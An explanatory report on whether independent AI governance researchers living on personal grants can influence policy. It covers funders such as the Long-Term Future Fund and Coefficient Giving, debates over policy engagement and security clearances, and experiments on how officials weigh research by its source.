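# Can grant-funded independent AI governance researchers influence policy?

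## Who funds independent AI governance research, and what the alternatives offer

AI governance is the laws, company policies, technical standards and international agreements that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI governance researchers study what those rules should be, whether they would work and who could enforce them. The subject areas in *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI governance projects from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, are a fair guide to the field. They include technical mechanisms (controls on computing power, tests of what a model can do), detailed proposals for government policy, rules that AI companies could adopt, international coordination, law, and analysis of how and when AI might cause a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving limited its call to catastrophic risks, so the list omits much of the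 work on issues like discrimination and copyright.

Most AI governance researchers have an employer, but independent researchers choose and carry out their own research while living on personal grants. An independent researcher and a think tank analyst could write the same paper about the same bill. But besides a salary, a job can bring a known name, colleagues, meetings with officials, unpublished work and sometimes classified information, which together make up institutional access. It is unclear how much of a researcher's influence on policymakers (elected officials, civil servants and advisers who take part in government decisions) comes from the research and how much from the access.

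"Impact" can mean readership, influence on a decision, or career preparation. Suppose an independent researcher writes a paper on how AI companies should report serious accidents. A civil servant might read it and do nothing. A ministry might write a reporting rule that it would otherwise have written differently, or not at all. Or nobody in government might read the paper, but it helps the researcher get a job at the ministry two years later. Evidence for one kind of impact is weak evidence for the others. Influence on a decision is the hardest to show, because it requires some idea of what the ministry would have done without the paper. Career preparation is hard to count as the impact of independent research, because any influence comes after the researcher has stopped being independent.

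Policy research analyzes what governments or companies should do, whether or not its author meets a policymaker. Policy engagement is direct contact with policymakers, such as briefings, private memos and meetings. Grants to individuals have mostly paid for research and study.

### How a personal grant works

The best-documented example is the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Applicants described a project and proposed a budget. They had to show they had the skills for the work through experience, credentials or an especially strong application. One fund manager investigated and adjusted the budget, then the fund's chair and the director of EA Funds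 reviewed the amount. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who ran the fund at the time, reported a median response time of 29 days.

Managers often set a stipend at roughly 70% of what they estimated the person would earn for similar work in industry. Someone who could earn $150,000 at a company would receive about $105,000 and be expected to work full-time. Applicants who had asked for close to the 70% figure got what they asked for.

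Many of the governance grants in the same report were far smaller than a year's living costs:

- $2,000 to Rory Gillis to map research on ideal AI governance
- $3,000 to John Bridge to study whether the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to share extreme profits, could work internationally
- $5,250 to an anonymous recipient for research on international AI standards
- $17,220 to Conor McGlynn to learn about AI governance before a PhD in science and technology policy

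The fund is known for backing individuals, but in April 2022 it paid $401,537 towards salaries and overheads at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. That was far more than it gave these four people together.

Larger stipends commonly ran for six months or a year, and researchers who wanted to continue needed another grant. Some kept getting grants for a long time. In the fund's next report, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described two years of support for Logan Smith, a technical AI safety researcher, at $40,000 every six months.

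Bergal and colleagues noted that an employer supplies health insurance, office space, operations support and some financial security, which a grant does not. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought that self-employed people should earn 20 to 40% more than employees to cover such costs. That is hard to reconcile with a stipend set 30% below the industry rate. Funding also proved insecure in mid-2023, when the fund ran short of money and put on hold the bottom 40% or so of the grants it would otherwise have made. One applicant commented under the report that they had emailed twice in four months without an answer, and a manager apologised for missing the emails.

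The fund's managers did not regard independence as the ideal. Thomas Larsen, who recommended $50,000 for a technical researcher, also encouraged the researcher to apply to AI safety organisations because he thought people are generally more productive there. He supported the grant because those jobs are scarce and the applicant would probably not get one. This is a reasonable but modest case for funding independent research, since it implies that a grant is better than no research at all but generally worse than a job at an organisation.

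### The Long-Term Future Fund's record and closure

Over its life the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of a little over $42,000 each. Only a small minority of these grants went to independent governance researchers. Others funded organisations, students, conferences, biosecurity projects and a large amount of technical AI safety work.

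The odds of getting a grant changed sharply within two years:

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Acceptance rate, without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate, with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

A desk rejection is one made without a full evaluation. Tighter funding explains more of the drop than application numbers, which did not rise. The fund received about 90 applications a month in early 2023 and about 75 a month over the following eleven months. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the fund raised its standard for funding at the end of 2022, when money for such projects shrank generally, and again during its own cash shortage, with a peak around September 2023. A rejection in late 2023 was therefore weaker evidence of a poor proposal than one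 in early 2022. The rates combine all fields, and the odds for governance work may have been different, particularly because managers held proposals for direct contact with policymakers to a higher standard.

In August 2026 the fund's managers announced that they were closing it. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained why in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. Parikh argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time doing the work they fund to form deep views about it. Parikh and the other managers had projects that seemed more valuable to them. The field had also changed since 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders ran large programmes.

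For independent governance researchers, the most important reason was legal. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds, bears the risk when a grant is legally complicated. Parikh said the complicated kinds included grants to individuals and grants for work close to policy, and a grant to an independent policy researcher is both. Parikh often most wanted to make these grants, but they took disproportionate time, and Parikh came to consider only what the charity could comfortably handle. Some proposals may have failed because of the paperwork, so the LTFF's grant list may understate how much good independent policy work was on offer.

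### What replaced it

EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund as the LTFF closed. The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and a starting grant of about $1 million, nearly all from the LTFF's remaining money. Individuals can apply at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page lists policy analysis and advocacy among the work it supports, with grants typically between $10,000 and $150,000. The fund still covers the legally awkward grants Parikh described, and EA Funds is working on ways to make them easier.

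At the LTFF's average grant size, $1 million pays for only about two dozen grants, though the fund hopes to raise several times more. Its main argument for small grants is that they start organisations. EA Funds thinks organisations are scarce, since fellowships and courses already train people, and wants to make founding one less risky. Researchers who plan to keep working alone are eligible, but the argument doesn't really apply to them. EA Funds promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026, which should show how many individuals received grants, but it does not appear to have come out by early December.

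Most of the LTFF's remaining money, about $2.8 million, was meant for existing applicants and for projects chosen through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka started in 2026. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how far, so no single committee chooses the grants. Donors who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. EA Funds expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* page listed the first round's grants as decided.

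Lightcone Commons also accepts applications from individuals. According to its *Apply for funding* page, it provides fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work qualifies as charitable, meaning that an established charity takes legal responsibility for the money. This deals with part of the problem that wore down the LTFF's managers, but not with favouritism. One reader of the closure announcement commented that in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. If so, an unknown researcher's lack of contacts is a disadvantage with funders as well as with officials.

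### Coefficient Giving's two routes

Coefficient Giving works on a different scale and has offered individuals two kinds of support. Its career grants, which remain open, pay for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and career exploration. Its *Career development and transition funding* page gives examples such as a law or public policy degree for someone who wants to work in government, or a year's sabbatical for a professor to explore AI safety or governance. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a brief budget, a CV and any university transcripts, and the funder aims to review applications within six weeks. In May 2026 it began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs similar grant programmes. Coefficient Giving expected the arrangement to last several weeks and kept the final decision.

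These grants pay for career preparation. Applicants have to explain how the activity will help them enter a career where they could reduce catastrophic risks. Grantees can do real research, but a proposal to spend two years writing policy papers with no later job in mind would be a poor fit.

The AI governance call paid for the research itself. It was open to people working independently and closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving typically preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for one or two years. It wanted other funders to take smaller projects, though applicants those funders had turned down could still apply. One person's stipend usually falls below $200,000, so although independent researchers were eligible, their projects were in practice too small unless they hired people or had already been turned down elsewhere. The funder also generally preferred research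 done at, or in close collaboration with, an established institution, because think tanks and academic labs can help plan a project, carry it out and get it to readers. Applicants without a track record could improve their chances by naming expert advisers.

Coefficient Giving closed the call to put more staff time into finding and filling gaps itself. It will probably open others but has set no date. The change may not suit independent researchers, since a funder searching for people will more easily find those in visible posts. In a similar, newer call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation invited researchers and writers, among others, to propose work on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. The call offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and closed on 23 October 2026.

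Among these funders, the main routes open in December 2026 are therefore the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and, for people on their way to a post, the career grants.

### What a post provides

A think tank gives a researcher the help that Coefficient Giving had in mind: colleagues who criticise drafts, staff who organise events and deal with the press, and a name that officials may already know. In exchange, it has a say in the researcher's topics and often in the conclusions. A government post offers more access and less freedom. A civil servant can see unpublished drafts, learn when a decision is due and sometimes write the options that a minister chooses between, but rarely decides what to work on and often cannot publish the results. Some posts also require a security clearance (government permission to receive classified information), which the employer sponsors.

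GovAI's one-year visiting post, Research Scholar, is closer to independent research. GovAI says scholars are free to pursue many kinds of project, including policy research, advising policymakers and starting an organisation. Each scholar meets a supervisor, typically every week or two, has a second mentor, and presents unfinished work to colleagues. Past scholars have used the year to work temporarily inside a government. The Research Fellow post is a longer-term version for people with substantial research experience, who also supervise junior researchers.

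| | LTFF stipend | GovAI Research Scholar | GovAI Research Fellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Commonly six months or a year | One year, not renewable | Two years, renewable |
| Typical pay | Often about 70% of industry pay | £75,000–£95,000 in London; $100,000–$150,000 in Washington | £84,000–£103,500 in London; $134,500–$170,000 in Washington |
| Health insurance | Not included | Included | Included |
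| Workspace | Not included | Office, or money for a coworking space | Office, or money for a coworking space |

GovAI prefers that people who focus on one government's policies live in or near its capital, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes plans for a larger presence in Washington. A personal grant can also pay rent in Washington, but it does not provide introductions.

GovAI's visiting year is probably the fairest comparison for a personal grant, because it lasts about as long and leaves the researcher nearly as free. But simply counting who went on to influence policy would be misleading. GovAI selects its scholars through a written application, a reasoning assessment, a paid work test, two interviews and reference checks, so they might well have done better than the average grant recipient without its help.

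## The arguments over contacts, trust and security clearances

Until it closed, the LTFF funded people to write about policy far more readily than to talk to policymakers. In *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, Sam Hilton (2022) complained that the fund hardly ever backed new projects that aimed to influence governments. It had supported Hilton's own policy work in 2019, but had rejected all five of the other applications Hilton knew of, which came from people who seemed competent.

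Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund at the time, replied that this was roughly right for projects that involved contact with policymakers, but that the fund regularly supported policy research, including AI governance research by individuals. Bergal set a much higher bar for projects that involved such contact and could think of only three grants for them in the previous year, two of which went to new projects. Policy experience weighed heavily in these decisions, as did the opinions of outside advisers, who often disagreed about which projects were good.

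The fund's public grant lists probably exaggerate the gap. Oliver Habryka, who thought he was the manager most sceptical of policy work, said nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants. The fund often referred the applicants it liked to private funders.

### Four risks and a missing upside

Bergal's first worry was that a project might push a harmful policy. A commenter named Ian answered that lobbyists, agencies, think tanks and the press fight over any serious proposal, so a newcomer's bad idea is unlikely to become law. Bergal accepted this for most grants. But the argument is an awkward defence of policy work, because the same obstacles also stop good ideas.

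Another worry was that a project could make AI safety a partisan issue. Ian thought election campaigns were much more likely to do that, and even they might not. Carrick Flynn had just run for Congress on effective altruist themes with money from large Democratic donors, and the cause had not become noticeably partisan. However, Flynn lost the primary, so he never faced a Republican opponent. Bergal agreed that this risk was also small for most grants.

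Bergal and Ian disagreed more about bad impressions. Bergal feared that clumsy advocates would make everyone concerned about the long-term future look incompetent or unrealistic. Ian replied that such people wouldn't get far enough to do much harm. Bergal answered that people who want meetings often get them, and the official forms an impression whether or not the policy goes anywhere. That seems right, especially for someone whose first meeting with an official is also their first attempt at policy work.

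Finally, a project might become so established in its field that later groups feel they have to work through it. Ian pointed out that officials already deal with a huge number of organisations and have many points of access. Bergal was thinking of the other groups, which may believe the field is already covered or find it awkward to compete. One person on a six-month grant is less likely to have this effect than a new think tank.

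Ian complained more broadly that funders examined the risks of acting but almost never the risks of staying out, such as leaving an official to take advice from someone worse. But Bergal said the rejected projects had mostly been turned down because they didn't seem to have much upside, since their policy proposals weren't very good.

Suppose a fund can pay for a paper or a series of meetings with officials, and it values a very good policy change at 100 points.

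| Project (invented numbers) | Chance of success | Value of success | Chance of harm | Cost of harm | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper | 5% | 100 | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| Meetings, strong proposal | 10% | 100 | 4% | 100 | 6 |
| Meetings, weak proposal | 10% | 30 | 4% | 100 | −1 |

If the proposal is strong, the meetings have a higher expected value than the paper, even with the risk of harm. If it is weak, they have a lower expected value, and eliminating the risk would not change that, because it would raise their expected value only to 3. So Bergal could be right to reject the projects even if Ian is right about all four risks.

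Hilton later disputed the point about proposals in the thread. There was a database of more than 250 of them, and in two years of policy work Hilton had never run out of low-risk things to ask for on AI. But Hilton agreed that AI policy in the UK had very little chance of reducing existential risk at that time.

Bergal's objection was stronger in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, than it is now. The European Union has since passed its AI Act and organised a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose models. A researcher can now suggest a specific improvement to a rule that officials are already enforcing, which is much easier than asking them to take up a new policy area.

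### Private work and trust

In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026) argues that much of the most influential work happens in private and depends on trust. Segerie co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and estimates that 70% of its work is invisible to outsiders. That invisible work consists of memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker.

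Segerie began by going into meetings with prepared talking points and an urgent message, an approach the essay calls the bazooka. This can work in a parliament with hundreds of members, where one bad meeting does little harm, but it is much riskier in a government where three or four people matter and all know each other. Segerie now tries to find out what an official is working on that month and help with it, perhaps by sending a short note or making an introduction, even when the subject isn't CeSIA's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to that concern. By then they trust each other, and Segerie can speak more directly about the risks.

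Segerie gives three examples of what CeSIA has achieved. It helped add questions on whistleblower protection, and on the point at which a model's risks become unreasonable, to the G7 Hiroshima AI Process's questionnaire for AI companies, whose answers are public. At UNESCO, a working group's draft report on red lines, meaning things that should never happen with AI, covered how people use AI but not how AI systems themselves behave, so CeSIA wrote that section and got it included. CeSIA also spent less than a day arranging for Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, to meet Hugo Travers, France's most-followed news YouTuber. Their interview has had more than 600,000 views, and CeSIA's work was private only in that few people know who introduced them.

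The first two examples are fairly good evidence that a small organisation can change official wording, but they don't show that any company or government then behaved differently. The 70% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes how one organisation works, not where influence in the field comes from. In a follow-up essay, *The current bottleneck is political will*, Segerie acknowledges a stake in the argument and tells readers to discount it accordingly.

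Segerie concedes to critics that public pressure may have created the conditions in which private advice could work, that access to ministers' advisers can end at the next election, and that briefings take time and are hard to scale. Segerie also concedes that much of CeSIA's strategy has to wait if the United States won't take part in international agreements. One of Segerie's main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns publicly and briefs legislators, objects that officials tend to cite language they already found acceptable, and Segerie takes this objection seriously.

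A commenter on Segerie's post called Tom, who works in the same French circles, raised what may be a bigger problem. Other researchers can criticise a bad paper, but almost nobody sees a bad private memo, so nobody corrects its author. If only a few officials matter, one careless adviser can also hurt everyone else's chances of influencing them without anyone finding out. An adviser who wants to stay trusted also has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Segerie acknowledges this last danger and says that advisers must at some point state what they really believe.

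None of this strictly requires an employer. 80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, also describes policymakers as short of time and heavily reliant on people they trust, and says many decisions are made in informal conversations. An official can come to trust someone with no affiliation, but that takes months, and a short grant may end first. The work also leaves the researcher with little to show the next funder, since researchers often can't publish the memos that helped officials. Segerie suggests producing enough public work to earn some standing and then stopping. That is reasonable for someone with a salary, but an independent researcher may need to keep publishing to stay funded.

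### Research without advocates

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which tried to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In a series of posts in 2025, Green-Lowe argued that most good ideas in AI governance are "orphaned", meaning that researchers publish them but nobody turns them into draft laws or takes them to legislators.

Green-Lowe used job titles on public websites and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance. That is about 3.6 researchers per advocate, which Green-Lowe rounded down to at least three. The count involved many snap judgements, and Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names. The count also understates advocacy by researchers. If every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as a professional, the ratio would still be nearly three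 to one.

Green-Lowe thinks this is backwards because research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, much as surveyors help builders. One surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but five can't do much for a single builder. This argument probably undervalues research somewhat, since every advocate can use the same paper, and it makes sense to discard most ideas before anyone drafts a bill. Green-Lowe was also appealing for money, as the Center had 30 days left before it would have to close. It later closed for lack of funding, as Jakub Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*.

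The argument also counts against affiliated research. One of the orphans was GovAI's Windfall Clause, which the LTFF later paid John Bridge to study. Five years after GovAI proposed it, Green-Lowe knew of nobody who had drafted the text a company would need in order to adopt it. Green-Lowe also criticised a 73-page report on extinction risk from RAND, a large research organisation with close ties to the US government, because it mainly recommended more research. In *AI policy and strategy research*, 80,000 Hours reports that several experts warned it that much AI governance research may turn out to be useless, and they did not limit this warning to people working alone.

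An independent paper that doesn't change policy is weak evidence that its author needed an affiliation, because many papers from well-known institutions don't change policy either. But an institution can pass the paper to a colleague whose job is to meet officials. Someone working alone has to meet them personally or find an advocate elsewhere, and advocates are scarce if Green-Lowe's count is roughly right.

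Green-Lowe advised researchers to draft the bill or company charter themselves, or at least to say which office should do what. A useful bill can be three pages long, and writing one doesn't require a post. But getting the details right may require contacts. When the Center had to decide which part of government should enforce its proposed law, it learned from staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that the institute did not want the job, which a review of the academic literature would probably have missed.

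### What independence is good for

Independent researchers can say in public what advisers often keep to themselves. Segerie describes insiders as cautious in their language and content with small improvements, while outsiders can talk openly about extinction or losing control of AI. A think tank that relies on a ministry for meetings has a reason to soften its criticism of it. Independent researchers don't face that pressure, although they may be less critical of the people who decide their next grant.

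Independent researchers can also choose questions that no employer wants to pay for. Marius Hobbhahn's *Some advice on independent research* lists this as one of the main situations in which working alone makes sense, along with side projects, gaps between jobs and a strong preference for flexibility. Habryka's scepticism about government work also supports working independently, since many people in policy had told him they found it very hard to think clearly inside government.

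Speed is a more mixed advantage. Independent researchers can drop everything to answer a government consultation without anyone's approval. But 80,000 Hours argues that because political opportunities are brief, it helps to be inside government when they arrive. Independent researchers may do better by preparing early. In *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*, Akash Wasil, who supervised fellows on a research programme in Cambridge, suggests that governments could suddenly become much more worried about AI and have only weeks to decide what to do. Officials might then read plans that seem premature now.

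Hobbhahn, writing mainly about technical AI safety, describes an apparent paradox in which people who can set and carry out a good research agenda will often get job offers, while people who can't are unlikely to do good work alone. In Hobbhahn's account of a typical independent project, the researcher runs into obstacles, narrows the question twice, and writes up something unfinished as the grant runs out. If independent work looks weak on average, the reason may therefore be who remains independent and how little supervision they get, more than independence itself.

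Most of the remedies involve talking to people sooner. Wasil advises researchers to choose specific readers before starting, such as officials at one agency, and ask some of them what would be useful. Wasil usually sends a one- or two-page outline to about ten people and says what kind of feedback would help. The finished product might be a short memo or draft legislation instead of a 20-page paper. Researchers should then email it to the relevant officials or find someone who knows them, because policymakers are unlikely to find it on their own. A commenter thought it could be reasonable to spend half of a project talking to people.

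80,000 Hours recommends that those without contacts start a blog and ask people whose judgement they respect for comments. If they have had no positive feedback and feel little sense of progress after about a month, it advises them to consider a fellowship or graduate programme rather than put much more time into working alone. A month is a sensible limit for testing whether research suits someone, but it is much too short to show whether the work will influence policy. Good feedback from other researchers also doesn't mean that an official would find the work useful.

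### Who can get a security clearance

An independent researcher can eventually find contacts, but can't apply for a security clearance without an employer. In the United States, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. According to its *FAQS*, people who already have a clearance can't nominate others, and only an employer can start the process, after deciding that a particular job requires access to classified information.

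Contractors follow similar rules. According to DCSA's guidance for company security officers, the company must hold its own clearance, and the candidate must work there or have accepted a written job offer. The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about their life, investigators check it, and government adjudicators decide eligibility. Non-citizens can receive only limited access, and only in rare cases. The process can take many months, so it could easily outlast a personal grant.

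Founding an organisation doesn't get around this, because DCSA does not let a company apply for its own clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the company must have a genuine need for access.

The UK also requires a sponsor. According to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, sponsors must register before starting an application, and UKSV returns any application without a valid sponsor. UKSV does not vet people speculatively or accept requests directly from applicants.

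US rules let a person with a security clearance see classified information only if they also have a "need to know". This means that someone authorised to hold the information has decided that the person needs that specific material for a lawful government task. A Top Secret clearance obtained for work on military logistics would not entitle its holder to read intelligence on Chinese AI companies. Writing an independent paper is not a government task, so a researcher who managed to keep a clearance would still have no right to use it for the paper.

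### Which questions need secret information

Many AI governance questions don't need classified information. A researcher can use laws, court cases and company documents to work out how to word an accident-reporting law, who should be liable when an AI system causes harm, or whether companies' published safety policies are consistent. Other questions do need it, such as what intelligence agencies know about a rival's military AI or about attempts to steal a company's models.

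Researchers without security clearances can learn from public sources which AI chips matter for export controls and which companies make them, but intelligence agencies may know much more about smuggling. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began studying export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI. Its researchers later testified to Congress on the subject, and its founding director became a technology and national security adviser to the president. Because they had a strong institution behind them, their success is better evidence that research using public sources can influence policy than that researchers can do so alone.

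The information that independent researchers lack is often unpublished but not classified. CeSIA could fix the UNESCO report because it saw the draft in time, and a security clearance would not have helped. AI companies' internal test results are also confidential without being state secrets. For most governance topics, then, lacking contacts is probably a bigger handicap than lacking a clearance.

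A clearance also limits what a researcher can publish. Before seeing classified material in the United States, a newly cleared person must sign a nondisclosure agreement, which still binds them after they leave the job. Some agencies also review former employees' manuscripts before publication, and the delay can mean that a paper comes out after the decision it was meant to inform. Cleared researchers may know that a popular argument is wrong but be unable to explain why in public. They can tell cleared colleagues, which may matter more than any paper, but outside researchers can't check the reasoning. An official who resigns to work on a personal grant loses access to the files but must still keep their contents secret.

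## Experiments on whether policymakers care who did the research

Funders and practitioners argue mostly from experience, where a good name, contacts and good work tend to occur together. If officials listen to a famous think tank, they may respect its name, know its staff or find its papers better. Experiments can separate these explanations. In a source experiment, officials all read the same research summary, but experimenters randomly choose whose name appears on it. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise similar, so if one group rates the summary much higher, the name almost certainly caused the difference, which is called the source effect.

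### University and think tank names in Canada

Carey Doberstein, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, ran such an experiment on policy analysts in the province's civil service. For *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2017), the analysts read summaries of research from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups on the minimum wage and on income splitting, which lets couples divide their income to pay less tax. Half of the analysts saw the real authors' names, and Doberstein shuffled the names for the other half. The analysts then rated each summary on a four-step scale from very credible to not credible at all.

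The analysts found academic research the most credible, followed by think tanks and then advocacy groups. In Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*, Doberstein gives two examples of how much the named source affected their ratings. A paper from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of all the minimum wage articles when it was correctly attributed. When the same excerpt appeared under the names of University of Toronto academics, the odds of an analyst choosing a higher credibility category rose by nearly 300%. For a paper that Toronto economists had written, those odds fell by 68% when Doberstein attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank.

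A change in odds sounds larger than the corresponding change in percentage. If, hypothetically, 30% of analysts had called the Fraser paper credible under Fraser's name, quadrupling the odds would raise that to about 63%, which is still a very large effect for a change of name. The typical effect was probably smaller, since Doberstein calls the differences extraordinarily large only "at times".

Doberstein (2017), in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research*, repeated the experiment in three more provinces and found the same pattern, including that analysts considered sources much less credible when they seemed more ideological. A conference version, *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (2016), covers 701 analysts in four provinces and describes a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups, regardless of the research's content. These results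 are not fully independent, because the same researcher used the same two topics and the samples seem to overlap.

In UBC Okanagan News' *Do think-tanks matter?* (2016), Doberstein worried that many officials take shortcuts and are "giving academics a free pass". The shortcut is partly reasonable, because someone who has only an excerpt can't check the data, and an author's reputation is some evidence of whether the data are sound. At work, an analyst could read the full paper or ask a colleague, which might shrink the source effect. But the effect could also be larger there, because the participants had to read every summary, whereas a busy analyst may never open a paper by someone they haven't heard of.

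A credibility rating also doesn't show whether an analyst will use the research. An analyst can find a paper credible and do nothing about it, or distrust its author and still use the numbers.

### A think tank's politics in Spain

García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, measured what officials did when they were sent research findings. Their experiment covered 5,678 Spanish municipalities with some tourism, and they emailed the findings to 4,736 of the local governments. In an earlier trial, small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as new photographs or details of local festivals, had increased overnight stays by 9%. The emails recommended these improvements, which cost almost nothing and which nearly all officials in a later survey considered politically neutral.

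The researchers randomly divided the municipalities into six groups of about 950. One group received nothing, and three received the same policy brief from different sources. The brief came from a think tank on the mayor's side of politics for one group, a think tank on the opposite side for another, and a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), whose name has no obvious link to either side of Spanish politics, for the third. The last two groups received a newspaper article, one from a paper on the mayor's side and the other from a paper on the opposite side. The think tanks and newspapers were real and well known, and had agreed to take part. Over the next seven months, coders who did not know which group a town was in checked whether anyone had made the recommended kind of edit to its page.

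Without any email, 2.55% of the pages got such an edit. The other groups compare with that figure as follows:

| Source named in the email | Change in share of towns with an edit (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Think tank on the mayor's side | +1.7 |
| Newspaper on the mayor's side | +1.7 |
| LSE professor | +0.9 |
| Newspaper on the opposite side | +0.4 |
| Think tank on the opposite side | +0.2 |

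A friendly source therefore raised adoption by about two thirds, while an opposing source did not raise it. The difference between the two is statistically significant. The estimate for the professor is too imprecise to distinguish from either no effect or the friendly think tank's effect.

A think tank's partisan name helps with some officials but not with others. If a think tank wrote to equal numbers of friendly and opposing towns, these estimates imply an average gain of about 0.9 points, the same as the professor's. The margins of error are wide, so the match is partly luck, but there is no sign here that a partisan think tank's name helps more than a neutral one across a whole country.

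The effects were also small in absolute terms. A gain of 1.7 percentage points in a group of 950 towns is about 16 towns. Before the results came out, 84 researchers had predicted that about 34% of towns with a friendly source would adopt the policy. Only about 4% did, even though the policy was nearly free and had good evidence behind it.

In a follow-up survey, García-Hombrados and colleagues told local policymakers about a study which found that road signs displaying the number of traffic deaths cause more accidents. Respondents were 18 percentage points more likely to believe the result when the messenger was a friendly think tank rather than an opposing one, and 21 points more likely when it was the LSE. The messenger mattered even though all respondents had read that the study appeared in the leading journal *Science*, so publishing in a good journal may not fully make up for an independent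 researcher's lack of an institution.

The experiment doesn't test whether a sender's name makes officials more likely to open an email, which is one important way a name can matter. Every email came from the same small tourism research centre, and recipients learned who was behind the brief only after opening the email. Callers had also phoned the town halls to say an email was coming. About 38% of the emails were opened, but the experiment can't show how many officials would have opened one from a stranger.

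### Regular contact with legislators

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of contact between researchers and policymakers. The trial began in 2019, focused on child and family policy, and involved 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers. In the offices that got the full programme, a trained member of the project's staff first met aides to ask about their priorities and what evidence they needed. The project then matched each office with suitable researchers, arranged meetings, and taught the researchers how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. Depending on what an office wanted, the researchers might write a fact sheet, give a briefing, testify or comment on a draft bill. The other offices received only publicly available research materials.

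Over six months, about 23% more of the offices with the full programme introduced child and family bills that contained research language, and about 21% fewer introduced bills without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce a child and family bill. This fits the programme's aim of getting more evidence into bills rather than producing more bills.

Staff attitudes changed less. Aides in the programme valued research 7% more as a way to understand issues, but no more as a way to shape a policy directly or defend a position they already held. This is fairly weak evidence, because only one of three attitude measures changed, with a p-value of 0.04. The bills are better evidence, though the coders counted references to research, and a bill that only called for a new study could qualify. A bill that refers to research is not necessarily better, and the trial did not measure whether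 more of these bills became law.

Researchers in the programme also learned more about lobbying rules and came to think that talking to policymakers benefited their own work more. Researchers who received only standard training materials became less engaged with policymakers over the same period, while those in the programme showed no significant drop. Support seems to help researchers stay engaged, but personal grants don't usually include it.

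This approach depends on people who can get a first meeting. Crowley and colleagues acknowledge that it may be out of reach for those who haven't already built relationships. The trial can show what contact achieves once an office has agreed to it, but not how an unknown researcher could get that agreement.

Email is a cheaper way to start. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive up to 75 emails during the COVID-19 pandemic, and compared them with 1,016 who got none. In each email, an academic linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet and offered to answer questions. Legislators who got the emails published 24% more social media posts using research language about COVID-19.

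This measures how politicians talk, not what they decide. For a researcher without contacts, a more useful result may be that each mailing led to an average of two substantial exchanges, such as a request for a meeting or an invitation to testify. Two is a tiny fraction of 3,000 legislators, but one person could do a lot with two good conversations. However, the academics had help that a stranger would lack. The project chose topics that legislative staff had already asked about and provided someone to run the meetings.

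### Whether the research itself matters

Two field experiments suggest that a paper's content matters to policymakers, not just its authors' names and relationships. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending bills. This raised cosponsorship by 60% over the usual rate. Legislators who received critical coverage of one bill became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. That is good evidence that the content mattered, since attention alone should have helped that bill as well.

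*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira et al., 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were due to attend a convention. The researchers invited a random group to a 45-minute session about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the chance that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. Averaged over everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, the effect was about 4 points.

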